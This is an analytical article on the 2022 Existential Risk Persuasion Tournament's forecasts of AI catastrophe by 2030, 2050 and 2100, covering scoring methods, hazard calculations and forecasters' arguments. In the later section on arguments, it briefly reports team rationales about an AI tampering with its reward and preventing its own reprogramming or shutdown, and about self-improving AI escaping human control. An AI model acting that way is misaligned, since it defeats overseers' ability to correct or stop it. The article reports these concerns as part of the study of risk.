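# Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100: how superforecasters and AI experts spread the risk over time

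## What the forecasters were asked, and how to read a probability with a deadline

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity by a stated date. Philosophers and AI researchers have published such estimates for years, mostly individually and often about quite different events. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put one set of questions to a large group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

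The forecasters estimated the probability that, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts put very little of the risk before 2030, though the experts' figure for that date was 35 times the superforecasters'. To interpret that gap between two very small numbers, readers need to know what would have counted as a catastrophe and what the forecasters stood to gain by being right.

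### The threshold and the deadline

About 8 billion people were alive in 2022, so the threshold was roughly 800 million deaths. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a design proposal that preceded the tournament, describes a hypothetical world war that kills 600 million people and puts that at about ten times the toll of the Second World War. Even that war would fall short of the threshold. A pandemic that killed 100 million people with an AI system's help would also fall short, though it would kill more people than the Second World War did. A takeover in which AI systems ended human control but left nearly everyone alive would not count either.

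Other well-known forecasts are for different events, which is easy to miss. A reader commenting on FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked why Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, had put AI risk by 2100 at 25% when the XPT superforecasters were so much lower. But Samotsvety's 25% was for a "misaligned AI takeover", assuming that no catastrophe came before the relevant kind of AI. The two groups very probably disagree, but we can't tell by how much from these two numbers because they are for different events.

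FRI asked separately whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date, according to its account of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar. Any such extinction would also be a catastrophe in the 10% sense, because AI couldn't reduce the population from 8 billion to 5,000 by 2100 without killing at least a tenth of humanity in some five-year period. If AI killed just under a tenth in every five-year period from 2022 to 2100, and no children were born, about 1.5 billion people would still be alive at the end.

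It is harder to define when AI has caused a death. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped design the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that FRI spent about six months on definitions and gave participants about three pages on what an AI-caused catastrophe meant. Participants interpreted it broadly in their written arguments, where Hadshar found bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains among the ways they thought AI might kill people. A plague that an AI system designed and released would therefore presumably count under AI, though it could equally count under engineered pathogens. FRI avoided counting such deaths twice by asking about total catastrophic risk separately instead of adding up the individual risks.

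"By 2030" is better read as by the end of that year than by its first day. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023), an economic study that uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe, gives the deadline as "by the end of 2030", and likewise for 2050 and 2100. A reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* worded the AI extinction question the same way, and the FRI analyst who replied did not correct the wording. Forecasters could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a little over eight years before the first deadline.

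### Who took part, and how

The tournament had 169 participants, evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post gives these two figures the other way round, but its results table lists 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI catastrophe, more than the 80 it says took part. The 80 experts covered every risk in the tournament, but the experts' figure for AI catastrophe comes from only the 30 AI experts who answered that question.

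FRI recruited experts by writing to university laboratories, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the invitation on, then chose from about 500 applicants. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, so the 30 were not a random selection. Readers of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out two more facts from the working paper. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts therefore come from people who were willing to spend months debating existential risks and who stayed to the end. AI researchers in general might have answered differently.

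The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the other teams had concluded and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words. FRI paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's forecasts well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

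### Two ways of rewarding a forecast

A forecast for 2030 can be checked in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that earns forecasters the most, on average, when they report what they really believe. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions so far, with the next wave due in 2030.

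This imposes little discipline on forecasts of rare events. The two groups' median probabilities for AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier penalties for these forecasts will be 0.00000001 and about 0.000012, on a scale where the worst possible penalty is 1. A bonus that depends on such a small difference gives forecasters little reason to choose carefully between the two probabilities. A decade without a catastrophe also won't show which forecast was better, because both made that outcome very likely.

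Even this was impossible for 2050 and 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the version Karger and colleagues proposed, the organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgments, so feedback comes within days instead of decades. The idea comes from Keynes's remark that the way to win a newspaper beauty contest is to guess which faces the other entrants will pick. The danger is that everybody settles on a convenient number unrelated to the truth. Karger and colleagues use game theory to argue that the rules must make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive, so that the only stable strategy is to study the question and assume that the other team is doing the same.

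Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works, at least over short spans. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon be resolved. A third of them gave their opinions unpaid, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. Nobody knows yet whether this carries over to questions about 2100. In the tournament, superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar attributes the whole advantage to their being better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts' views equally well. Superforecasters are a small group who have been talking to each other for years, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other.

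On the XPT's long-run risk questions, Karger explained, participants gave their own belief, which earned them nothing, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, which could earn them a reward. FRI's report relies mainly on the unrewarded answers. So when a forecaster's estimate of the risk climbs steeply between 2030 and 2050, the conditions of the forecast have changed along with the date, because only the 2030 estimate could be checked against events within eight years.

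Karger and colleagues found in the journal article that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They suggest that people feel freer to confirm what they already think when the date that could prove them wrong is further away. That is a reasonable suspicion, but somebody who sincerely expected dangerous systems to arrive in the 2040s would produce the same pattern, and the forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right.

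A forecast as small as 0.01% should not be read as a measurement, because the way a question is presented can greatly change the answer. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. After it showed the same people the true probabilities of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. Part of this drop was due to anchoring. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on offer. As of 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, whose answers are presumably more stable.

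### Cumulative probability, interval probability and hazard

Each answer in the tournament is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time up to the deadline. In an invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2022 gives 2% for a catastrophe by the end of 2030, 10% by the end of 2050 and 20% by the end of 2100. These figures can't fall as the deadline gets later, because a catastrophe in 2027 would count toward all three. A forecaster who thought all danger would be over by 2050 would give the same figure for 2050 and 2100.

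Subtracting one cumulative probability from the next gives the interval probability, the chance that the event falls between two deadlines. The invented forecaster's interval probabilities are 2% up to 2030, 8% from 2031 to 2050 and 10% from 2051 to 2100, so half of the total risk lies after 2050 and a tenth before 2031. This division of the total among periods is the forecast's time profile.

But the periods have very different lengths, and fifty years have more room for a disaster than eight. The annual hazard allows for this. It is the yearly chance of the event, given that it has not yet happened. Write F(a) and F(b) for the cumulative probabilities at two dates a and b. The chance of reaching b without a catastrophe, 1 − F(b), equals the chance of reaching a without one, 1 − F(a), multiplied by the chance of getting safely through the years between. If the hazard is a constant h, that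 last chance is e^(−h(b − a)). Solving for h gives

h = −ln[(1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a))] / (b − a)

For the middle period the ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. Its natural logarithm is −0.085, and dividing by 20 years and dropping the minus sign gives 0.0043, or 0.43% a year. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate and not a yearly probability, but at this size the two are almost identical.)

| Period | Cumulative probability at the end | Interval probability | Annual hazard |
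|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 2% | 2% | 0.25% |
| 2031–2050 | 10% | 8% | 0.43% |
| 2051–2100 | 20% | 10% | 0.24% |

The cumulative figures and the interval probabilities both rise throughout, but the hazard drops by almost half after 2050. This forecaster thinks a year in the 2040s is more dangerous than a year in the 2060s. Anyone who looked only at the cumulative figures of 2%, 10% and 20% would conclude the opposite.

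The formula gives only an average for each period, so the same 8% could come from twenty equally risky years or from eighteen safe years followed by two very dangerous ones. The exact deadline also affects the first period's average, though the effect is small compared with a 35-fold disagreement. If "by 2030" meant the start of that year, the invented forecaster's 2% would cover seven years instead of eight, and the hazard would be 0.29% a year.

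### Medians and means

FRI mostly summarizes the dozens of forecasters' answers with the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.6%. If the most worried person lowers their answer from 40% to 10%, the mean falls to 3.6% but the median stays at 2%.

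When probabilities are very small, the mean and median can differ by a factor of thousands. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but according to the FRI analyst's reply under the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of them initially gave 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer adds about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, which is about 2,500 times the median. The median is therefore a good guide to what a typical member thinks but a poor one to the harm the group as a whole expects.

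The difference between two medians can also misstate how much risk forecasters put on the years between, because the median forecaster for 2030 may not be the median forecaster for 2050. Suppose three forecasters give 0%, 2% and 5% for 2030 and, in the same order, 10%, 3% and 6% for 2050. The medians are 2% and 6%, a difference of 4 percentage points, but two of the three forecasters put 1% on the years between and the third puts 10%.

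## The 2022 forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The table gives the XPT's medians for AI catastrophe from Hadshar, along with the ratio and the gap between the groups.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |

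The ratio shrinks as the deadline gets later, while the gap in percentage points grows from a third of a point to almost ten. The gap is the measure needed to work out how many deaths each group expected, and by that measure the groups disagree almost entirely about the later decades. The ratio better shows that they expected different things of the 2020s, but it can mislead, because an expert who answers 0.35% still sees a 99.65% chance of getting through 2030 without an AI catastrophe.

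Catastrophes that humanity survives make up most of the risk in both groups' forecasts at every date. The median forecasts of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38% for superforecasters, and 0.02%, 1.1% and 3% for experts. Subtracting these from the medians for catastrophe leaves roughly 0.01%, 0.70% and 1.75% for superforecasters, and 0.33%, 3.9% and 9% for experts. Extinction's share of the risk rises from about 1% by 2030 to 18% by 2100 for superforecasters, and from 6% to 25% for experts.

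### How each group divided its risk

The next table shows interval probabilities and annual hazards calculated from these medians, counting eight years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030.

| | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 78 years | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| **Superforecasters** | | | |
| Interval probability | 0.01% | 0.72% | 1.40% |
| Share of total risk | 0.5% | 34% | 66% |
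| Annual hazard | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| **AI experts** | | | |
| Interval probability | 0.35% | 4.65% | 7.00% |
| Share of total risk | 3% | 39% | 58% |
| Annual hazard | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

The superforecasters put two-thirds of their risk after 2050, which is unremarkable because almost two-thirds of the years also fall after 2050. It is much stranger that they put only a two-hundredth of the risk in the first eight years, which are a tenth of the whole period. This makes their yearly risk for those years about a twentieth of their average for the period. The experts also thought the 2020s safer than average, but they put the yearly risk at a quarter to a third of their average.

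This helps explain the 35-fold ratio for 2030. If the experts had divided their 12% over time in the same proportions as the superforecasters, they would have given about 0.06% for 2030. That is nearly six times the superforecasters' figure, because the experts' total for the century is nearly six times as large. They actually gave 0.35%, about six times that 0.06%. The 35-fold ratio is therefore the product of two disagreements of about the same size, one over how dangerous AI is this century and the other over how soon the danger begins.

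The annual hazard is highest between 2031 and 2050 for both groups. For the superforecasters, it rises almost thirtyfold after 2030 and falls by about a fifth after 2050. For the experts, it rises about five and a half times after 2030 and falls by about a third after 2050.

The thirtyfold rise in the AI hazard is more believable than the later drop of a fifth. The superforecasters also forecast catastrophes with natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, with medians of 0.0026% by 2030, 0.015% by 2050 and 0.05% by 2100. There is little reason to expect asteroids or eruptions to become more frequent this century, so the yearly hazard should be constant. Calculated the same way as for AI, however, it roughly doubles, from about 0.0003% a year up to 2030 to 0.0006% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.0007% after that. If the medians can be off by a factor of two for natural catastrophes, the drop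 of a fifth in the AI hazard may mean nothing, but the thirtyfold rise is much too large to dismiss in this way. The average for 2051 to 2100 could also hide a very dangerous decade in the 2050s or 2060s.

Subtracting medians can also misplace some of the risk. Nobody can consistently put more risk on 2031–2050 than on the whole period up to 2050, so the median of the superforecasters' individual figures for 2031–2050 can't be above 0.73%. Subtraction gives 0.72%, which is at most slightly too low but could be much too high. For 2051–2100, subtraction could be wrong in either direction. The shares and hazards above describe a hypothetical forecaster who gave the median answer every time. Anyone who needs exact profiles can calculate them for each person from the individual answers FRI has released.

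### Nuclear war as a comparison

The superforecasters spread the risk of nuclear catastrophe, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity, much more evenly over time. Their medians were 0.50% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. They thought it fifty times as likely as AI catastrophe by 2030 but less than twice as likely by 2100. About an eighth of their nuclear risk falls before 2031, a third between 2031 and 2050 and the rest after 2050. The annual hazard is about 0.063% in the first period, 0.067% in the second and 0.045% in the third, so it hardly changes at 2030. This pattern makes sense for weapons that already exist and that somebody could fire in any year. The superforecasters evidently didn't think of AI this way, since in 2022 they were forecasting the effects of something nobody had built yet.

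They also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, at 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. The AI median equals about 1% of that figure for 2030, 19% for 2050 and 24% for 2100. The medians come from separate questions and needn't add up, but the upward trend is fairly clear.

The superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2030, but more likely to do so by 2050 and 2100. Their median forecasts for extinction through nuclear war were 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100. Their forecasts for AI were ten times lower for 2030, three times higher for 2050 and five times higher for 2100. (Hadshar overstates both of the later gaps by describing them as roughly an order of magnitude.) The superforecasters thought a nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity but doubted that it would kill everyone.

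This may be why they were more willing to spend money on AI than their catastrophe forecasts would imply. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin.

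Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or may expect AI itself to make wars and engineered diseases more likely. He couldn't rule out that some participants were simply too pessimistic and others too optimistic. But general pessimism can't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because they were closest together on nuclear war and furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI.

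### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, so FRI looked separately at the 20% of each group who best predicted other participants' answers. Their medians for AI catastrophe were lower than the full group's at every date.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, best fifth (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
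| AI experts, best fifth (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters in these subgroups nearly agree on the risk by 2050 and differ by less than a factor of two for 2100, but the experts' figure for 2030 is still 30 times the superforecasters'. Both subgroups placed the risk even later than their colleagues did, with only about 0.05% of the superforecasters' total and 1% of the experts' falling before 2031. Unlike in the full groups, the annual hazard rises after 2050, from about 0.023% in 2031–2050 to 0.028% for the superforecasters and from about 0.024% to 0.051% for the experts. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the full groups' fall after 2050.

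The forecasters who scored better may have been less worried for reasons unrelated to insight into AI, and it is also doubtful whether reciprocal scoring works over decades. If people assume that others think roughly as they do, anyone who believed in low numbers would predict the superforecasters' low numbers well without any special skill. Karger and colleagues found part of this pattern when they saw that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This shows that those believers misjudged the other participants, but not whether they misjudged AI.

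The expert sample also has only five people, so the median is one person's answer, and replacing one or two of them could change it completely. The superforecasters' figures are slightly more reliable because they come from 16 people, and their figure for 2100 (1.82%) is close to that of the full group (2.13%).

### How far to trust the smallest numbers

The superforecasters' 0.01% for 2030 is one chance in 10,000, and the 35-fold ratio depends on it. People usually round probabilities this small to figures like 0.1% or 0.01%. If the superforecasters' median had been 0.1%, the ratio would have been 3.5, and they would have put nearly 5% of their century's risk before 2031, a larger share than the experts did instead of a smaller one. A few people changing their minds wouldn't move a median of 88 answers that far, but asking the question differently might.

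In FRI's survey of the public, the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100, like the one for extinction by AI, was far lower when people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the list of examples. It was 1 in 15 million, compared with 5% when people gave a percentage, a 750,000-fold difference. The examples ranged from a coin toss to the chance that a newborn baby becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and included the lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000).

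The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had changed both the answer format and the examples, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which change was responsible. One thought that 0.1% sounds low and one in a thousand sounds high, though they are the same probability, so people who only want to say "possible but very unlikely" will give very different figures in the two formats. Another attributed more of the effect to the examples, since nearly anyone who has just read about lightning and presidents will be thinking of odds in the millions. The follow-up survey supports the second view, because several people simply chose the lowest number on the list.

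Karger cited Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of someone whose estimate didn't match her stated optimism. Khan told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she settled on perhaps 15%, five times the median AI expert's figure for 2100.

Reference points can raise estimates as well as lower them. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to one in 70,000. He said the true figure is about one in 50,000. This is a single case, and Karger doesn't claim that examples help on average. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov, one of FRI's collaborators, was leading a larger experiment to test this with rare events whose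 true frequency is known. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers.

An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought a different format would not have changed the XPT's results as drastically, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers support this. At least half of them put extinction by 2030 at one in a million or less without being given a comparison such as lightning, so they clearly didn't think 1% was the smallest number available. The experts' long-range figures, a few per cent, are closer to those that fell sharply in the public survey. But even among superforecasters, an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would change estimates by a factor of 750, far more than the 35-fold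 difference between 0.01% and 0.35%.

The forecasters also disagreed most about 2030, the nearest date. The AI experts' answers on extinction by then spanned about ten orders of magnitude, while most of their answers for 2100 were much closer together. At least one superforecaster answered exactly zero at every stage, and a reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* objected that nobody can be infinitely sure of survival. Some of the zeros may be rounded. Changing a zero to one in a trillion wouldn't change the median, so these answers distort the results less than they would distort an average on a logarithmic scale.

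The tournament itself may have anchored some forecasts. Its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate. The estimates that Hadshar collects for comparison have deadlines of 2070, 2100 or 2120. If the material for participants was similar, it would have anchored their long-range forecasts but given them no reference point for 2030. This could exaggerate the contrast between the dates, though it's hard to say by how much.

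### Effort and selection

Several participants later complained about the quality of other people's answers. One recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who expected fewer than 100 more humans ever to live. Another estimated that only a third of the team had joined in the discussion, but someone else thought the best conversations came in the later stages, after many people had stopped paying attention. A participant who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, and then often waited more than a week for teammates to respond, by which time the details were no longer fresh.

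Karger accepted some of this criticism when Rodriguez and Harris raised it with him. He had read the discussions as they happened and found some of them excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He also thought that FRI had asked too many questions. But he argued that critics can always say participants should have thought for longer, and that these participants had thought for longer than those in any earlier study of the subject. The number of questions probably affected the AI answers less than most, because everyone had to answer the main questions about existential risk and only a random selection of the others.

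A few muddled answers would barely change the median of 88 superforecasters, but they could change the median of 30 experts more. It isn't clear whether FRI removed such answers.

The effect of the high dropout rate among experts is harder to assess. Karger considered it a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds but not for the final forecasts, because those who stayed had hardly changed theirs and those who left probably wouldn't have either. This argument is weaker for AI than for the other risks, because the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first, private round to 3% at the end. The superforecasters' median fell only from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' figure may have halved because of persuasion, news from outside the tournament, or the departure of the more worried experts. Karger advised against putting much weight on the change.

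The experts' ties to effective altruism probably raised their figures for AI, though the 42% who had been to a meetup is a share of the experts on all the risks, not only AI. A reader of the announcement suggested another bias. Superforecasters already enjoy forecasting tournaments, but spending four months on the XPT was an odd choice for a busy academic, so the academics who agreed may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposed giving all the participants personality tests and recruiting a third group of academics who don't work on existential risk.

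These selection effects mostly concern how much risk the experts forecast, and less how they spread it over time, since a person who is too ready to believe in AI catastrophe might expect it in any decade.

### Samotsvety's higher estimate

Estimates from outside the tournament were mostly above the superforecasters' 2.13%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that anyone can join, put the chance of an AI failure that reduces the population by more than a tenth by 2100 at 3.99%. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers on existential risk, found a 5% chance of superintelligent AI killing a billion people by the same date. Both events are similar to the tournament's, and both estimates fall between those of the tournament's two groups.

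Samotsvety (2022) gives a much higher figure, a 25% chance that AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend end up in control by 2100. The group published it in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. Its eleven forecasters gave answers from 3% to 91.5%, which the group combined using a geometric mean rather than the median. It dropped the highest and lowest answers, converted the other nine to odds (25% is odds of 1 to 3) and took the ninth root of their product.

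A takeover can fall short of the XPT's threshold, and AI could also kill a tenth of humanity without taking over, for instance if people used it to make a weapon. Samotsvety's other condition, that no catastrophe comes before AI advanced enough to plan and act strategically, can't explain much of the difference. With a 5% chance of such an earlier catastrophe, the unconditional figure would still be almost 24%.

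Samotsvety also tried to find out how much effective altruism explained its result. Five of the eleven forecasters had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group, and their combined estimate was 14%. That is still more than six times the XPT superforecasters' figure but close to the AI experts' 12%, though the XPT forecasts were for a different event. Some Samotsvety members are superforecasters, so a good forecasting record doesn't by itself lead to low estimates.

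Asked under the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* which group deserves more trust, an FRI analyst pointed to the XPT's larger sample and its rewards for accuracy, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. The guess about their knowledge is at least partly right, since Samotsvety had spent several weekly meetings going through a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and about five members had some technical background in AI. The member who published Samotsvety's figures ranked them above any average of superforecasters while admitting to bias. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement added that Samotsvety had done especially well in the blogger Scott Alexander's yearly forecasting contests, though that is a small sample and isn't direct evidence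 about forecasts for 2100.

Samotsvety's survey included only one deadline for takeover, so its 25% doesn't show how the risk is spread over time, as the XPT's forecasts do. The closest evidence is a remark that when Samotsvety's members discussed Carlsmith's report, nearly all of them seemed to put at least 5% on AI disempowering humanity by 2070, and many at least 10%. They evidently expected a substantial part of the risk to fall within fifty years, but we don't know how much of it they expected in the 2020s.

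## Why forecasters in 2022 put early risk low or high

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. Hadshar quotes nine teams' summaries on AI risk, from the teams FRI numbered 336 to 344. The summaries seldom include who made an argument or how many people agreed with it, so they are better evidence of what people said than of how widely they believed it. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar warning about FRI's own overview of the AI debate, for which analysts condensed about a million words.

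The most vivid arguments are about extinction. Several teams doubted that an AI would hunt down remote tribes, and team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. These are good reasons to think that some people would survive, but an AI could kill a tenth of humanity in big cities alone. The teams gave other reasons for their forecasts of AI catastrophe, and only some of these can explain why both groups put so little of the risk before 2031.

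### Reasons that hold at any date

AI can cause a catastrophe by a given year only if AI capable of it exists by then. The probability of catastrophe by that year is therefore the chance that such AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it kills a tenth of humanity by that year.

Many of the arguments for low risk concern only how dangerous capable AI would be, regardless of when it arrived. Team 341 noted that killing a tenth of humanity is a high bar and would take a huge logistical effort. Team 337 expected people to find "ingenious ways to stay alive". It also thought that AI systems that meddled in human affairs would rather control people than destroy them, because people are useful. Team 342 argued that AI would strengthen defences as well as attacks, though the defences might lag by some years.

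Suppose these points persuaded the AI experts to halve their forecasts for all three dates. Their medians of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 would fall to about 0.18%, 2.5% and 6%, but the share of the century's risk that comes before 2031 would still be 3%. Arguments like these can lower a forecaster's estimate for the whole century, but they can't explain why the superforecasters put the yearly risk in the 2020s at a twentieth of their yearly average for the century.

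Several arguments for high risk, if convincing, are likewise reasons to raise all three forecasts. An AI expert on team 341 worried that a system trained to maximize a reward might tamper with the reward if that were easier than earning it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down, and a system able to foresee this would have a reason to stop them. Team 341 added that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Teams 341 and 337 both distrusted companies that develop AI for profit.

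The logistical argument is weaker against catastrophe than against extinction. Team 337 thought an AI would need only firm control of supply chains to do major harm, and cited the disruption during the COVID pandemic. That disruption came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity, so the example gives the team's claim only limited support. The logistical argument could still affect how the risk is spread over time. An AI in 2028 would have far fewer robots and automated factories to use than one in 2080, so it would need more help from people, who might refuse.

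### Why the 2020s looked safe

Teams 337, 341 and 342 all recorded doubts that existing methods could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. One member of team 337 called current research "a dead end for AGI". Deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, improves in a fairly regular way as developers add computing power and data, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. The doubters thought that the improvement would stall, or that it would continue without producing general intelligence, so AGI would require a new discovery.

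Money was another possible obstacle. On a separate question about spending, team 341 cited an estimate that if the cost of the largest training runs kept growing as it had before 2018, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. Team 340 thought the best reason to expect the growth in computing power to last until 2030 was the chance that new hardware, such as optical neural networks, would suddenly make computing cheaper.

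These doubts support a low forecast for 2030 only if the missing discovery or money would take more than eight years to arrive. Team 340 itself wrote that breakthroughs are extremely hard to predict, which is a reason to be unsure about 2030 rather than confident. Someone 95% sure that progress would stall before AI became dangerous would still see a 5% chance that it wouldn't. The remaining arguments would have to cut that 5% by a factor of 500 to reach the superforecasters' 0.01%.

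Some forecasters also distrusted the people making predictions about AI. In their rationales on extinction and on AGI dates, teams noted that AI had missed predicted dates before, and named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as someone whose bold claims hadn't come true. A reader's comment on Hadshar's post quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and found that many fellow superforecasters thought the latest progress was more of the same hype. McCluskey could see why, because to someone who follows AI through the headlines, it has seemed about thirty years away for 75 years. His main success in changing a mind was with a participant who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality. That participant became less sure after McCluskey recommended the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject.

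By 2022, the most recent forecasting errors had been underestimates of AI progress, although a long history of overly optimistic predictions was still a fair reason to discount early dates. Team 344 pointed to a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated that year's progress on most AI tests. Team 341 noted that Metaculus's forecast date for AGI had moved 15 years closer within months. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group it reviewed has shortened its estimates in recent years. The size of the change has varied, and in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that FRI began in 2025, was still AGI by 2050.

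Team 341 expected delay for a more unusual reason. It thought hostile governments, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners short of computing power would attack AI systems, for instance by corrupting training data or sabotaging server farms, and that these attacks would slow progress and at times reverse it. This is possible, but conflict could just as well speed AI up. Team 339 said wars might either halt research or start an arms race.

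Finally, some members of team 341 expected people to see the danger and keep AI away from obvious means of mass killing, above all sole control of nuclear weapons. Team 337 thought that laws and technical safeguards would probably limit the risk while AI was in its early stages. If people never hand over control, the risk is lower at every date, but if they are careful only at first, the risk moves to later decades.

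Team 339 expected people to become less cautious because handing decisions to AI would be efficient and convenient. This dependence would take years to build up, so even this argument adds more to the risk after 2030 than before it. Some members of team 337 doubted that people would become cautious at all, because the threat sounds strange and people have more immediate ways to die, such as cancer and car accidents.

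### Why some expected danger sooner

Team 343 reported that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades, or between 2032 and 2052, and that AI built for particular tasks was often ahead of predictions. Some members of team 337 argued that even a fraction of the previous 78 years' growth in data processing would make computers vastly more powerful in "just a couple decades", or around 2042. Both arguments support a high forecast for 2050. They add much less to the forecast for 2030, which is one reason the AI experts, too, put only 3% of their risk before 2031.

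Self-improving AI could bring the danger sooner. Team 341 described an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, then uses its new abilities and the resources they bring to improve itself further. Team 339 feared that this loop would run too fast for people to understand or control. If AGI arrives this way, the weakness of today's systems is little reassurance, because the final stage could take months. But the loop requires an AI that can do research on its own, so a forecaster who thinks such a system is decades away can accept the argument without raising their 2030 forecast. A fast loop also wouldn't be enough to give an AI new weapons, which Team 343 stressed require experiments and manufacturing as well as intelligence.

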